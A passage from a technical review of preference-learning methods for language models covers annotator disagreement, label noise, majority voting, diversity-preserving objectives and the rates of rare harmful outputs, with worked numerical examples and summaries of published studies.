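A developer who knows how the pool differs from the public can reweight the annotations. In the opening example, the group supplies 5 percent of annotators but makes up 20 percent of the public, so each of its annotations would count four times and everyone else's 0.84 times. This raises the label share of A from 33 to the correct 42 percent. Reweighting cannot represent a group with no annotators, and when a group has only a few, it can amplify any personal quirks they have. In a team of 40, for example, 5 percent is two people, and each would account for a tenth of the weighted data.

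A proportional mixture instead trains one policy per group and picks among them at random, weighted by each group's share of the population. With standard training, the group's policy almost always gives A and the other policy almost never does, so the mixture gives A 20 percent of the time. This does not reflect the preferences of the 30 percent of people outside the group who also prefer A. If each policy matches its own group's label shares, the mixture gives A 42 percent of the time.

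A calibrated mixture sets its weights by comparing the combined output with measured opinion. Choosing the group's standard policy 42 percent of the time would correct the output on this question, but the same weights could be wrong for the next.

Training directly on survey results avoids the need to define groups. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on questions from Pew Research Center surveys. When asked how high a priority the US government should give to education spending, for example, 54 percent of respondents called it a top priority, 34 percent important, 8 percent a lower priority and 4 percent something that should not be done. As in the survey training by Skobelev and colleagues, the loss is lowest when the model's distribution of answers matches the respondents'.

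Jo measured the remaining error by how much probability would have to move between options, and how far, for the model's answers to match those of real respondents. The Political Compass test of Soft Preference Learning does not compare the model with real respondents.

| Method | Average distance from survey answers |
|---|---|
| Original model | 0.22 |
| One temperature for all questions | 0.17 |
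| Fine-tuning, on unseen questions | 0.13 |
| Best temperature for each question, chosen using its true answers | 0.11 |

The temperature results indicate how much breadth alone can achieve. For one-letter answers, changing the temperature has the same effect as changing α in Soft Preference Learning. A single temperature achieved a little over half of the improvement from fine-tuning. Survey data can correct a model that favors the wrong answer, but temperature cannot, because it doesn't change how the model ranks the options.

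Population data also have limits. Jo found that transfer to other topics depended on how closely those topics were related to the training questions. On an open-ended task based on the game show *Family Feud*, the distance from human answers fell by only 7 percentage points on unseen questions, to 0.67, and the model lost some of its creative ability. A survey, like an annotator pool, also leaves out the views of people it did not reach.

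### When the minority view is prejudiced

Methods that protect a neglected viewpoint can also protect a prejudice. Suppose that a tenth of annotators belong to a group in which 90 percent prefer a response that demeans an ethnic minority to a respectful one, and that 2 percent of the other annotators share that preference. The demeaning response then has a label share of 10.8 percent. The table assumes that the starting model is equally likely to give either response and that the annotator pool is representative of the public.

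| Method | Frequency of the demeaning response |
|---|---|
| Standard training, β = 0.1 | about 7 in 10 billion |
| Soft Preference Learning, β = 0.1, α = 0.2 | 0.003% |
| Preference matching on majority-vote labels | 0% |
| Preference matching on all labels | 10.8% |
| Proportional mixture of standard policies | 10% |
| Proportional mixture of matched policies | 10.8% |
| Training on survey answers | 10.8% |
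| MaxMin-RLHF, with or without shared traits | 50% |

In this case, majority vote works well, and the methods that most faithfully represent people reproduce the prejudice at its actual rate. That rate would be correct for a researcher simulating a survey, but in an assistant, about one answer in nine would demean some of the users.

MaxMin-RLHF does worst because it counts the prejudiced annotators as a full group. The 50 percent rate of demeaning responses assumes that each group's scores average zero. Adding 1 to both of the prejudiced group's scores would lower the rate to 34 percent. Even if the starting model gave the demeaning response only 1 percent of the time, the optimum at a β of 0.1 would still be 50 percent. Shared traits are meant to improve reward estimates for small groups, but better estimates would make this outcome more likely when the prejudiced group is tiny.

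Developers can reduce the problem by changing how they define groups. When MaxMin-RLHF sorts annotators by their choices, a shared prejudice may be what distinguishes one cluster from another. If developers define groups by age or region instead, prejudiced annotators will usually be a minority within each group, and that group's reward will favor the respectful response. But averaging within these groups would also hide a legitimate minority opinion spread across ages and regions.

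## When disagreement between annotators is noise

Matching label shares makes sense only if the shares measure something worth reproducing. When a question has a right answer and some annotators get it wrong, a policy that matches the label shares repeats their mistakes at the same rate. The best argument for standard training is that it overrides those mistakes.

### The case for following the majority

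Suppose a prompt has one correct and one incorrect response, the starting model favors neither, and each annotator independently picks the correct one 70 percent of the time. Under preference matching, the model is correct 70 percent of the time, no better than a single annotator. Standard training at a β of 0.1 raises the odds from 7:3 to about 4,800:1, so the model is correct 99.98 percent of the time. With Soft Preference Learning, the model is correct 98.6 percent of the time at an α of 0.2 and 84.5 percent at an α of 0.5.

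Careless labeling can do similar damage even when annotators all hold the same view. Suppose everyone prefers the good response, but 20 percent of labels are random clicks. Half of those clicks land on the bad response, so it receives 10 percent of the labels. Preference matching then produces the bad response 10 percent of the time, while standard training with a β of 0.1 would almost never produce it. A 20 percent noise rate is not extreme, since *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) cites higher rates in many preference datasets.

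The exponent 1/β can be interpreted here as a lead in votes. If two responses are equally likely to be correct before any votes and each annotator is right with probability p, each net vote for a response multiplies its odds of being correct by p/(1 − p). A ten-vote lead therefore gives odds of (p/(1 − p))^10. The policy favors the response by the same odds when β is 0.1. A ten-vote lead is the expected result of polling 25 annotators who are right 70 percent of the time, or about 500 who are right 51 percent of the time. Standard training uses the same exponent regardless of the number of labels.

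Slocum and colleagues got their best results from settings between standard training and full matching. They offer label errors as one explanation, but did not test it by varying the amount of noise. Where annotators are indifferent, as between two synonyms, neither choice is a mistake, and sharpening would reduce variety without improving accuracy.

### When most annotators are wrong

The argument for sharpening resembles Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If voters judge independently, a larger group is more likely to reach the right verdict by majority vote when each voter is right more than half the time, and less likely when each is right less than half the time. The table shows the chance that the majority is right.

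| Annotators voting | Each right 70% of the time | Each right 45% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 45% |
| 3 | 78% | 43% |
| 5 | 84% | 41% |
| 11 | 92% | 37% |
| 101 | over 99.99% | 16% |

Sharpening the policy has the same two effects. If 45 percent of labels favor the correct response, standard training at a β of 0.1 produces that response only 12 percent of the time. Preference matching produces it 45 percent of the time, so it is more accurate in this case.

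Average accuracy can hide this problem. Suppose annotators are right 90 percent of the time on three quarters of prompts, but only 10 percent of the time on the rest, which involve common misconceptions. Their average accuracy is still 70 percent. Standard training makes the model almost always right on the first group and almost always wrong on the second, for an overall accuracy of about 75 percent. Preference matching achieves 70 percent. Sharpening now gains only 5 points instead of 30, and asking the model with standard training again no longer reveals any doubt about the misconceptions.

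Annotators do share errors of this kind. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) told Anthropic's crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful but did not expect them to check many facts. The crowdworkers often preferred responses with broken web links. Adding more crowdworkers with the same habit would only have made a majority vote for those responses more certain.

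### Majority vote before training

Developers can also sharpen preferences before training by replacing all the labels for a pair of responses with the majority's choice. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, show that this repairs a flaw in the usual reward model. Suppose 60 percent of annotators rank three responses A, B, C and the other 40 percent rank them B, C, A. A beats each rival by 60 to 40, but B has the highest average win rate because it wins 40 percent of its comparisons with A and all of its comparisons with C. A reward model trained on every label therefore scores B highest.

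With majority labels, the reward model instead ranks responses by how many others each one beats, a method known as the Copeland rule. A beats two and B beats one, so A comes first. The researchers prove that if every annotator ranks all the responses, this method always puts a response first when more than half of annotators do.

They also prove that when each pair has exactly one label, ordinary training already gives the highest score to any response that defeats every rival. But here a response "defeats" a rival if the one person who labeled the pair chose it. The theorem does not show that the reward model recovers the preferences of a larger population, or that the annotator was right.

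Majority relabeling also limits what a diversity-preserving objective can do, because it discards the disagreement the objective is supposed to preserve. If every annotator judges the same pair, a 60–40 split becomes unanimous, and even preference matching will give the majority's choice nearly all the time. If a few randomly chosen annotators judge each of many similar pairs, some disagreement survives, though less as the number of votes per pair increases. For annotators who are right 70 percent of the time, the majority label would be correct for 78 percent of pairs with three votes each and 92 percent with eleven.

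Majority vote is a poor choice where the minority has noticed something the others missed, as the toxicity results of Ali and colleagues suggest. It can also create a preference where there is none. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on MultiPref, a dataset with four annotators per pair. On pairs that most annotators had called a tie, the model trained on majority labels gave its favored response a 66 percent chance of being preferred, on average. Training on every label reduced this only to 58 percent. At 58 percent, standard training with a β of 0.1 would still make the favored response 96 percent of the output.

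### What the 37 percent figure measures

To support the idea that labels are noisy, Slocum and colleagues cite a 37 percent disagreement rate between annotators in HH-RLHF, the Anthropic dataset they trained on. They add, citing Cai and colleagues, that much of this disagreement is probably random.

The figure of about 63 percent comes from Bai and colleagues, who measured agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers, not among the crowdworkers themselves. The comparison covered only about 320 examples, which Bai and colleagues suspect were a poor sample because their reward model was several points less accurate on them than on the full test set. Agreement among InstructGPT's annotators was higher, at about 73 percent, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports 77 percent for a separate group that had produced no training data.

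A 37 percent disagreement rate between researchers and crowdworkers is also not the same as a 37 percent error rate. If two people are each right with probability p and make independent errors, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Agreement of 63 percent then implies that each is right about 75 percent of the time. If the researchers were always right, the crowdworkers would be right 63 percent of the time. If the questions had no right answers, the disagreement rate would not measure errors at all.

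Other evidence suggests that HH-RLHF contains noise. The largest reward model, trained on the crowdworkers' labels, agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, as one would expect if training averaged out some individual mistakes. When *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) flipped labels at random in several datasets, reward models trained on HH-RLHF became uncertain sooner than most others, which may mean that its labels were already noisier. But HH-RLHF also contains many pairs of similar responses, and people can reasonably be indifferent between those.

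### Why annotators disagree

Zhang and colleagues looked for the causes of disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. In 39 percent of MultiPref pairs and 24 percent of HelpSteer2 pairs, annotators favored different responses and at least one expressed more than a slight preference. The researchers read a sample of 100 such pairs from each dataset and assigned one or more causes to each pair.

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
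|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

The researchers conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences rather than annotators' mistakes, which weakens the case for treating all of it as noise. But they inferred these causes from the responses and did not ask the annotators for their reasons. Length was the most common cause, and a preference about length can reflect either a need for detail or a bias, so calling it a matter of taste does not settle whether it is worth keeping.

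Some disagreement comes from the question annotators are asked. *Safe RLHF* (2023) reports that crowdworkers agreed 61.65 percent of the time when asked for one overall preference, but 69.00 percent on helpfulness and 66.53 percent on safety when asked about each separately. Presumably, some annotators weighed the two qualities differently when they had to combine them into a single label. Separate questions can remove this kind of disagreement without overruling any annotator.

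### Judgments that change

Annotators also disagree with themselves. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that many annotations record no settled preference. In PRISM, a dataset of conversations with people in many countries, one annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on a 100-point scale. In PluriHarms, where annotators rate how harmful prompts are, one person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems and 0 to an equivalent request in different words. When the same annotator in that dataset rated two equivalent prompts, the ratings differed by more than 30 points 16.7 percent of the time.

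The researchers classified 44 cases in PRISM where an annotator gave the same exchange two ratings at least 15 points apart. They judged that 57 percent reflected no real preference and 32 percent reflected a preference formed on the spot. For example, an annotator gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. These percentages cover only cases already known to be inconsistent, so they don't estimate rates for the whole dataset.

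Annotators' consistency in PluriHarms was related to their harm ratings. The more consistent half rated prompts about 13 points more harmful than the other half. For 18.6 percent of prompts, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on whether the prompt was harmful. The scale may explain part of this pattern, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

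If the effect is real, sharpening makes the choice of annotators matter more. Suppose that removing inconsistent annotators raised the share of labels favoring a refusal from 48 to 52 percent. With preference matching, the model would refuse 4 percentage points more often, while standard training at a β of 0.1 would raise its refusal rate from 31 to 69 percent.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, consider a passing influence that many annotators could share. They suggest that stressful working conditions might alter what annotators reward, for instance by making strong emotional validation more appealing. In their model, the label share of a response is an average over the states that annotators are in:

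label share of A = sum over states of (fraction of labels given in that state) × (preference for A in that state)

If annotators' states vary independently around a stable preference, the effects average out like other noise. But if working conditions push many annotators in the same direction for a long time, collecting more labels will not remove the effect, and checks based on agreement between annotators may miss it.

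Suppose annotators prefer a measured reply to a strongly validating one 60 percent of the time when rested and 30 percent when under strain. If strained annotators supply a tenth of the labels, 57 percent of all labels favor the measured reply, and a model trained the standard way at a β of 0.1 produces that reply 94 percent of the time. If they supply half, 45 percent of labels favor the measured reply, and the model produces it 12 percent of the time. Under preference matching, the frequency falls only from 57 to 45 percent. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, but no measurements. Most public evidence of psychological strain concerns content moderation and safety labeling, not preference comparisons.

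### Telling opinion from error

The simplest test for noise is to ask the same person again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of answers to their own past questions and repeated 75 of the comparisons three days later. They favored the same response 68 percent of the time. The rate was 74 percent when they had first called one response much better and 59 percent when they had called it slightly better. If each person had a fixed preference and sometimes recorded the wrong response at random, 68 percent would imply an error rate of 20 percent per label. The true error rate may be lower, because some people may have changed their minds or switched to calling the responses equal.

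In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were. They agreed only modestly on overall similarity, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.37. Yet when they rated a pair again after a long delay, every new rating was within one point of the original on a five-point scale. This suggests that the annotators had stable but different standards.

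Asking annotators the same question again cannot identify a stable mistake, because someone who believes that muscle turns into fat will probably favor the same wrong answer next week. Ghafouri and colleagues add that annotators can be consistent while interpreting the question differently, as when one takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean supportive.

Comparing groups of annotators can show whether their disagreement follows a pattern that random error would not produce. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) studied MultiPref, in which two crowdworkers and two experts judged each pair of responses. In the 2,885 comparisons where each group was unanimous, the groups chose opposite winners 9.2 percent of the time. Random error could produce this rate even if experts and crowdworkers had the same preferences. If each annotator independently chose the better response 82 percent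 of the time, with no ties, the groups would choose opposite winners in about 9 percent of such comparisons. The two experts also gave different labels about half the time.

If groups really differ, annotators should agree less across groups than within them, and the difference should recur on similar prompts. *NUTMEG* (2025) uses this idea in a statistical model that estimates each annotator's competence and identifies where groups consistently diverge. In its tests, the model recovered the labels of separate groups and reduced the influence of spam. A consistent group difference is evidence against random error, but it does not prove that the difference is one of legitimate opinion, because one group may share a misconception.

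Asking annotators for their reasons comes closer to separating errors from real disagreement. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) had four annotators decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither, and explain each label. At least a month later, the annotators judged whether each explanation, including their own, made sense, without seeing who had written it. The study counted a label as an error if everyone who had given it rejected their own explanation.

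By this standard, 37.6 percent of the 500 items contained an error. Removing the errors reduced the average number of different labels per item from 1.76 to 1.50, so about two thirds of the labels beyond the first on each item remained. The researchers had chosen items on which people were known to disagree, and seeing other explanations may have persuaded some annotators to abandon a defensible view. The task also differs from comparing chatbot responses, although the same procedure would work there. On the same kind of task, *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025) found that annotators who reasoned in the same way usually chose the same label.

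Sorting prompts by type takes less work but is a rougher guide to which disagreement is noise. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, sorted 150 examples by whether the prompt had one correct answer or several. They had three people estimate how many users out of ten would prefer each response. A reward model's predictions had a correlation of 0.80 with these estimates for prompts with one correct answer, but 0.57 for the others. A developer could use a low α for prompts with one correct answer, where disagreement is more likely to be error, and a higher α for the rest.

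Developers who can estimate the error rate don't have to choose between reproducing the errors and exaggerating the majority. If each label is wrong with probability e, regardless of which response the annotator prefers, then

corrected share = (label share − e) / (1 − 2e)

Correcting for an error rate of 20 percent raises a label share of 60 percent to 67 percent, and a share of 80 percent to 100 percent. A policy that matched the corrected shares would drop responses that received votes only by mistake, but would still reflect real disagreement.

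Experiments support correcting or removing noisy labels, though they don't test either approach together with preference matching. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) trained reward models with losses designed to withstand label noise. These models outperformed standard methods on HH-RLHF and a summarization dataset, even when no labels had been flipped to add noise. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024) compared remedies and found that filtering the data worked best. The formula above assumes that errors are equally likely in both directions. If careless annotators tend to be more permissive, as the PluriHarms ratings suggest, developers would need a separate error rate for each direction.

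## Harmful outputs that most annotators reject

Preserving diversity is hardest to defend for responses that nearly everyone would reject. In the earlier example, the harmful response with 10 percent of the labels appears about 3 times in 10 billion answers under standard training, in 0.0017 percent of answers under Soft Preference Learning with α at 0.2, and in 10 percent under preference matching. No developer would accept a 10 percent rate in an assistant. Whether 0.0017 percent is acceptable depends on how many people use the model.

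### Small probabilities at scale

If a model gives a harmful response with a probability of 0.0017 percent and users send such prompts a billion times, it would give that response about 17,000 times. A model at the optimum of standard training would probably never give it. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans et al., 2025) points out that a deployed model may answer billions of queries, so even a one-in-a-million failure is a large risk.

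The risk of a harmful response falls quickly as annotators approach agreement. If 1 percent of labels favored the harmful response, Soft Preference Learning would produce it about once in 10 billion answers with α at 0.2, and once in 10,000 with α at 0.5.

Rare failures are also hard to detect. A developer who samples n answers and finds no failure can be 95 percent confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/n, so ruling out a rate of 0.0017 percent takes about 176,000 answers without a failure. Average scores don't help either, because a harmful response that scored 10 points below the usual one and appeared 17 times per million would lower the average reward by only 0.00017. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) similarly argues that training models to minimize average loss leaves them prone to very bad outputs on a few rare inputs.

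### Refusal rates under wider sampling

Zhang and colleagues tested whether Verbalized Sampling, their method of asking a model for several responses with probabilities, weakens refusals. They gave six models 353 harmful prompts from the StrongREJECT benchmark. The models refused 98.22 percent of the time when asked for one response, 97.45 percent with Verbalized Sampling, and 97.20 percent when asked for a plain list. With two variants of Verbalized Sampling, they refused 97.81 and 97.91 percent of the time. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the method does not compromise safety.

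Average harm changed very little. The share of prompts that the models failed to refuse rose from 1.78 to 2.55 percent, or about three more prompts per model. The reported spread around each average was over a percentage point, so the rise may be due to chance. If it is real, asking for several responses probably caused it, since asking for a plain list did slightly worse. Some of the added variety was harmless, because the models also varied their refusals. When asked about starting a forest fire, one model sometimes declined in a sentence and sometimes explained the danger. But Verbalized Sampling doesn't change a model's weights, so these results are weak evidence about training with an entropy bonus.

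Sampling more widely from a model raises the chance that it gives an unsafe response. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in seven models, using the prompts that each model refused when it always chose the most probable token. Under wide sampling, 91.9 percent of the responses to these prompts were still refusals, on average. Yet for 14.5 to 38.2 percent of the prompts, depending on the model, at least one response in ten was a coherent non-refusal. This second measure is closer to the worst case than the average is, which matters when a user or a program draws many responses to the same prompt.

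If every prompt were equally likely to fail, a refusal rate of 91.9 percent would mean that 57 percent of prompts failed at least once in ten draws. The observed range is lower, which suggests that failures cluster on certain prompts, or that some of the lost refusals were incoherent text rather than answers. The test set also included harmless prompts, so some lost refusals may have been improvements.

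To preserve refusals while adding variety, Howard and colleagues' program first checks whether the model's most probable response is a refusal. If it is, the user gets that response. Otherwise, the program discards it and samples widely. This raised the share of preserved refusals from 91.9 to 98.3 percent, and at least 98.1 percent of the other prompts still received ordinary wide sampling. The method does not help with harmful requests that the model would have answered anyway.

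Wang and colleagues measured how much variety Llama-3-8B lost in alignment, and recovered some of it by letting the base model write some words of each response and the aligned model the rest. On open-ended prompts, human judges found the combined output more varied than the aligned model's in 79 percent of comparisons. They also rated its quality higher, at 4.04 out of 5 against 2.83. Neither measure covers refusals. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that added diversity might amplify harmful outputs without safeguards, and recommend standard content filtering.

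Their concern is reasonable, because the base model contributes to each response and has had no safety training. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) takes the opposite approach and penalizes tokens that are more probable under the base model than under the aligned model. On harmful prompts, this kept Llama 3.1 8B's probability distributions far from its base model's throughout the response, but that distance doesn't measure how many answers were harmful.

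### Why ordinary training stops reducing rare harm

The figure of 3 in 10 billion assumes that standard training reaches its optimum, but Zhao and colleagues explain why it may not. Reinforcement learning directly lowers the probability of a bad response only when the model produces that response during training. As bad responses become rarer, this happens less often and progress slows.

The equation that Sinha and colleagues derived for training without a penalty illustrates the slowdown. If two responses start out equally probable, reducing the worse one to one in a million takes about 9,000 times as long as reducing it to 1 percent, whatever the reward gap. Real models generalize between similar responses, which should speed up the reduction. Even so, standard training may leave a rare harmful output far more probable than 3 in 10 billion, which would narrow standard training's advantage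 over an objective whose optimum leaves that output at 0.0017 percent.

Zhao and colleagues' method, RePULSe, adds a second model that learns to produce low-scoring responses during training. The main model continues with ordinary reinforcement learning and also learns to make those responses less likely. In a small test with two-token completions, the researchers could calculate the total probability of offensive words exactly. Standard methods reduced this probability quickly and then almost stopped, while RePULSe kept reducing it to a much lower level. The average reward was nearly the same for all methods, so tracking only that average would not have revealed the difference.

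Zhao and colleagues then trained models with 135 million and 1 billion parameters on 20,000 prompts. RePULSe offered a better trade-off between average reward and the share of very low-scoring responses, with half as many updates to the main model. The advantage depended on training close to convergence, which they achieved with strong KL penalties (β of 0.2 and 2). With weaker penalties, ordinary reinforcement learning did better if it made twice as many passes through the data.

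The larger tests also counted a response as bad only if the reward model gave it a very low score, so they would have missed any harmful response that the reward model scored higher. For the 1-billion-parameter model, each run drew 10,000 test responses, too few to measure one-in-a-million failures. Zhao and colleagues add that a capable version of the second model could do serious damage if someone stole or released it.

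RePULSe only adds a term to the training objective, so developers could in principle combine it with an entropy bonus. The bonus would spread probability among good responses while RePULSe's term made the worst ones less likely.

### Filtering first and spreading afterward

An entropy bonus shrinks all reward gaps alike, but a threshold can treat harm differently from small differences in quality. With a threshold, the objective excludes responses that score too low, then spreads probability over the rest regardless of score.

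Excluding unacceptable outputs does not by itself preserve variety. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* notes that training on average reward can amplify existing differences between equally rewarded outputs. Suppose a model gives one acceptable response 40 percent of the time, another 20 percent, and an unacceptable one 40 percent, with a reward of 1 for either acceptable response and 0 for the unacceptable one. Under the equation from Sinha and colleagues, when the unacceptable response has fallen to 1 percent, the first acceptable response has risen to 88 percent and the second has fallen to 11 percent. Each acceptable response gains in proportion to how often the model produces it, so the more common one's lead keeps growing as long as the model still produces the unacceptable response.

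A weak KL penalty may not prevent this. With β at 0.02, Dymetman's symbol sequences collapsed again for all eight random starting models he tried, even though 99.6 percent of the output was valid on average.

A requirement on average quality cannot replace a threshold either. *Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (2026) maximizes entropy subject to a quality constraint. The optimal policy is proportional to exp(λ × reward), where the required quality determines λ. This policy has the same form as preference matching with an adjustable entropy weight, α = 1/λ, so it excludes no response. If the average reward had to stay within 0.1 of the best possible score, the harmful response with 10 percent of the labels would still appear in 4.6 percent of answers.

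Developers who want an even spread above a threshold can level the reward instead. Suppose each response that scores at least the threshold receives

leveled reward = c − β × ln(starting probability)

where c is the same for all of them. The optimal policy under the usual KL penalty multiplies each starting probability by exp(leveled reward/β). The starting probability cancels out, which leaves every acceptable response with a weight of exp(c/β). All acceptable responses become equally probable, however the annotators or the starting model ranked them. Responses below the threshold keep their original rewards, and c must be high enough to make them rare. Without the logarithmic term, they would keep the starting model's proportions.

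### Diverse Preference Optimization

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, apply a threshold when they choose training pairs. For each prompt, the method works as follows:

1. The model writes a pool of responses, and a reward model scores them.
2. The method finds the range between the lowest and highest scores. Responses within a chosen percentage of that range from the top form the good set, and those within the same percentage from the bottom form the bad set.
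3. From the good set, it selects the rarest response as the preferred one.
4. From the bad set, it selects the most common response as the rejected one.
5. The model trains on these pairs with ordinary DPO.

When the percentage is zero, the method reduces to DPO on the best and worst responses. At 50 percent, every response belongs to one of the two sets. A response can count as rare because the model gives it a low probability, because it uses uncommon words, or because another language model rates it as rare.

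In one test, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had to generate random characters, each with a first name, a birthplace and an occupation, in a fixed format. Before training, more than 10 percent of the characters were named Astrid. The table compares the original model with versions trained on pairs they generated during training. Diversity is the number of different values divided by the number of valid outputs, averaged over the three attributes.

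| Model | Diversity | Valid outputs | Reward model score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 24.1% | 45.5% | 0.141 |
| DPO | 8.5% | 99.99% | 0.139 |
| Diverse Preference Optimization | 54.1% | 99.8% | 0.141 |

The method's outputs were about six times as diverse as DPO's, with almost no loss of validity. The comparison with the original model probably understates the gain, because that model produced fewer than half as many valid outputs, which left fewer chances for repetition. Every valid output earned the same reward, so the good and bad sets both contained all the valid outputs. To preserve validity, Lanchantin and colleagues added separate pairs that contrasted a valid output with an invalid one.

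In another test, the model listed five words for a story with a given title. With the percentage at 30, the model trained with Diverse Preference Optimization used 74.6 percent more distinct words than the one trained with DPO, but its reward score was 6.4 percent lower. The original Llama model also expanded the lists into full stories. Loosening the threshold to 50 percent gave these stories the most varied vocabulary, but they scored lower than stories written from the untrained model's lists (0.153 against 0.161).

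The results on these creative tasks do not show how the method handles harmful responses. Judging by its rules, it would rarely choose an obviously harmful response as the preferred one, provided the pool contained something much better. But if every response in the pool were harmful, the highest-scoring ones would still form the good set, because the threshold is relative to the pool.

The rules also do little to directly suppress rare harmful responses. A response with a probability of one in a million appears in a pool of 100 about once every 10,000 prompts. Even then, the method rejects the most common response in the bad set, so the training pair could include a dull answer instead. The method can therefore reduce average harm without doing much about the worst case, for which a method like RePULSe would be more useful.

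### What a biased threshold lets through

A threshold can block only outputs that the reward model scores poorly. Lanchantin and colleagues found that their reward model did not penalize lists that broke the five-word rule, so they manually set those scores to zero during evaluation. Biases toward length and agreement are harder to correct with a threshold, because the reward model gives both higher scores and those same scores set the threshold.

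Suppose the starting model is equally likely to give each of five answers about sleep, and the reward model adds 0.6 points to long answers. Under the leveled reward, every answer that scores at least 1 counts as acceptable.

| Answer | Score on content | Score with length bonus | Standard training, β = 0.1 | Leveled reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and accurate | 1.0 | 1.6 | 96% | 33% |
| Short and accurate | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2% | 33% |
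| Long and padded | 0.6 | 1.2 | 2% | 33% |
| Short and less complete | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1% | about 0% |
| Long, with a dangerous dose | −2.0 | −1.4 | under 1 in a trillion | about 0% |

The threshold keeps out the dangerous answer despite its length bonus, because the bonus is small compared with the penalty for harm. It also cuts the total share of long answers from 98 to 67 percent. But the padded answer passes only because of its length, and leveling then raises its share of the output from 2 to 33 percent. Standard training ranked it far below the long, accurate answer, whereas leveling gives every answer above the threshold the same reward. If the threshold used content scores, only the two accurate answers would pass, and half of the output would be long.

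Diverse Preference Optimization would handle the same five answers differently. With the percentage at 30, its good set would include every answer except the dangerous one, because that answer's very low score stretches the range. Without the dangerous answer, the range would shrink to 0.7 points. The good set would then contain only the long, accurate answer and the bad set only the short, less complete one, which would teach the model to write at length. The rarity measure can also introduce a length bias. In tests by Deshpande and colleagues, it led the method to select much shorter stories.

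Agreement with a user's false belief can pass the threshold in the same way. In the earlier example, the starting model endorses the belief 30 percent of the time, and the two kinds of response differ in reward by only 0.2. If the threshold were low enough for both to pass, a leveled policy would endorse the belief half of the time, even on prompts where annotators preferred the correction. If the threshold fell between the two scores, the policy would nearly always give whichever response had the higher reward. Diverse Preference Optimization might do worse than leveling when both responses are in the good set, because the endorsement is rarer and the method could therefore select it as the preferred response.

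A threshold can also exclude good responses, such as replies in African American Language when the reward model is biased against the dialect. Suppose that scores follow a bell curve and replies in the dialect score half a standard deviation lower than equally good replies in mainstream English. A threshold that admitted 50 percent of the mainstream replies would admit 31 percent of the dialect replies, and a stricter one that admitted 10 percent of the mainstream replies would admit only 3.7 percent of the dialect replies. Raising the threshold to keep out more harm would make the dialect even scarcer among the accepted replies, and spreading probability over those replies could not bring back the excluded ones.

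Replacing the reward model with a language model as judge would not avoid the problem. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, a survey by Song (2026), reports that these judges also tend to favor longer responses. A single cutoff for every prompt could also be strict for one question and lenient for the next, because preference data do not put scores for different prompts on a common scale. Developers would need separate judgments of what is acceptable, such as ratings against a fixed safety standard. They could then correct the reward for length or agreement before using it to compare the responses that pass.
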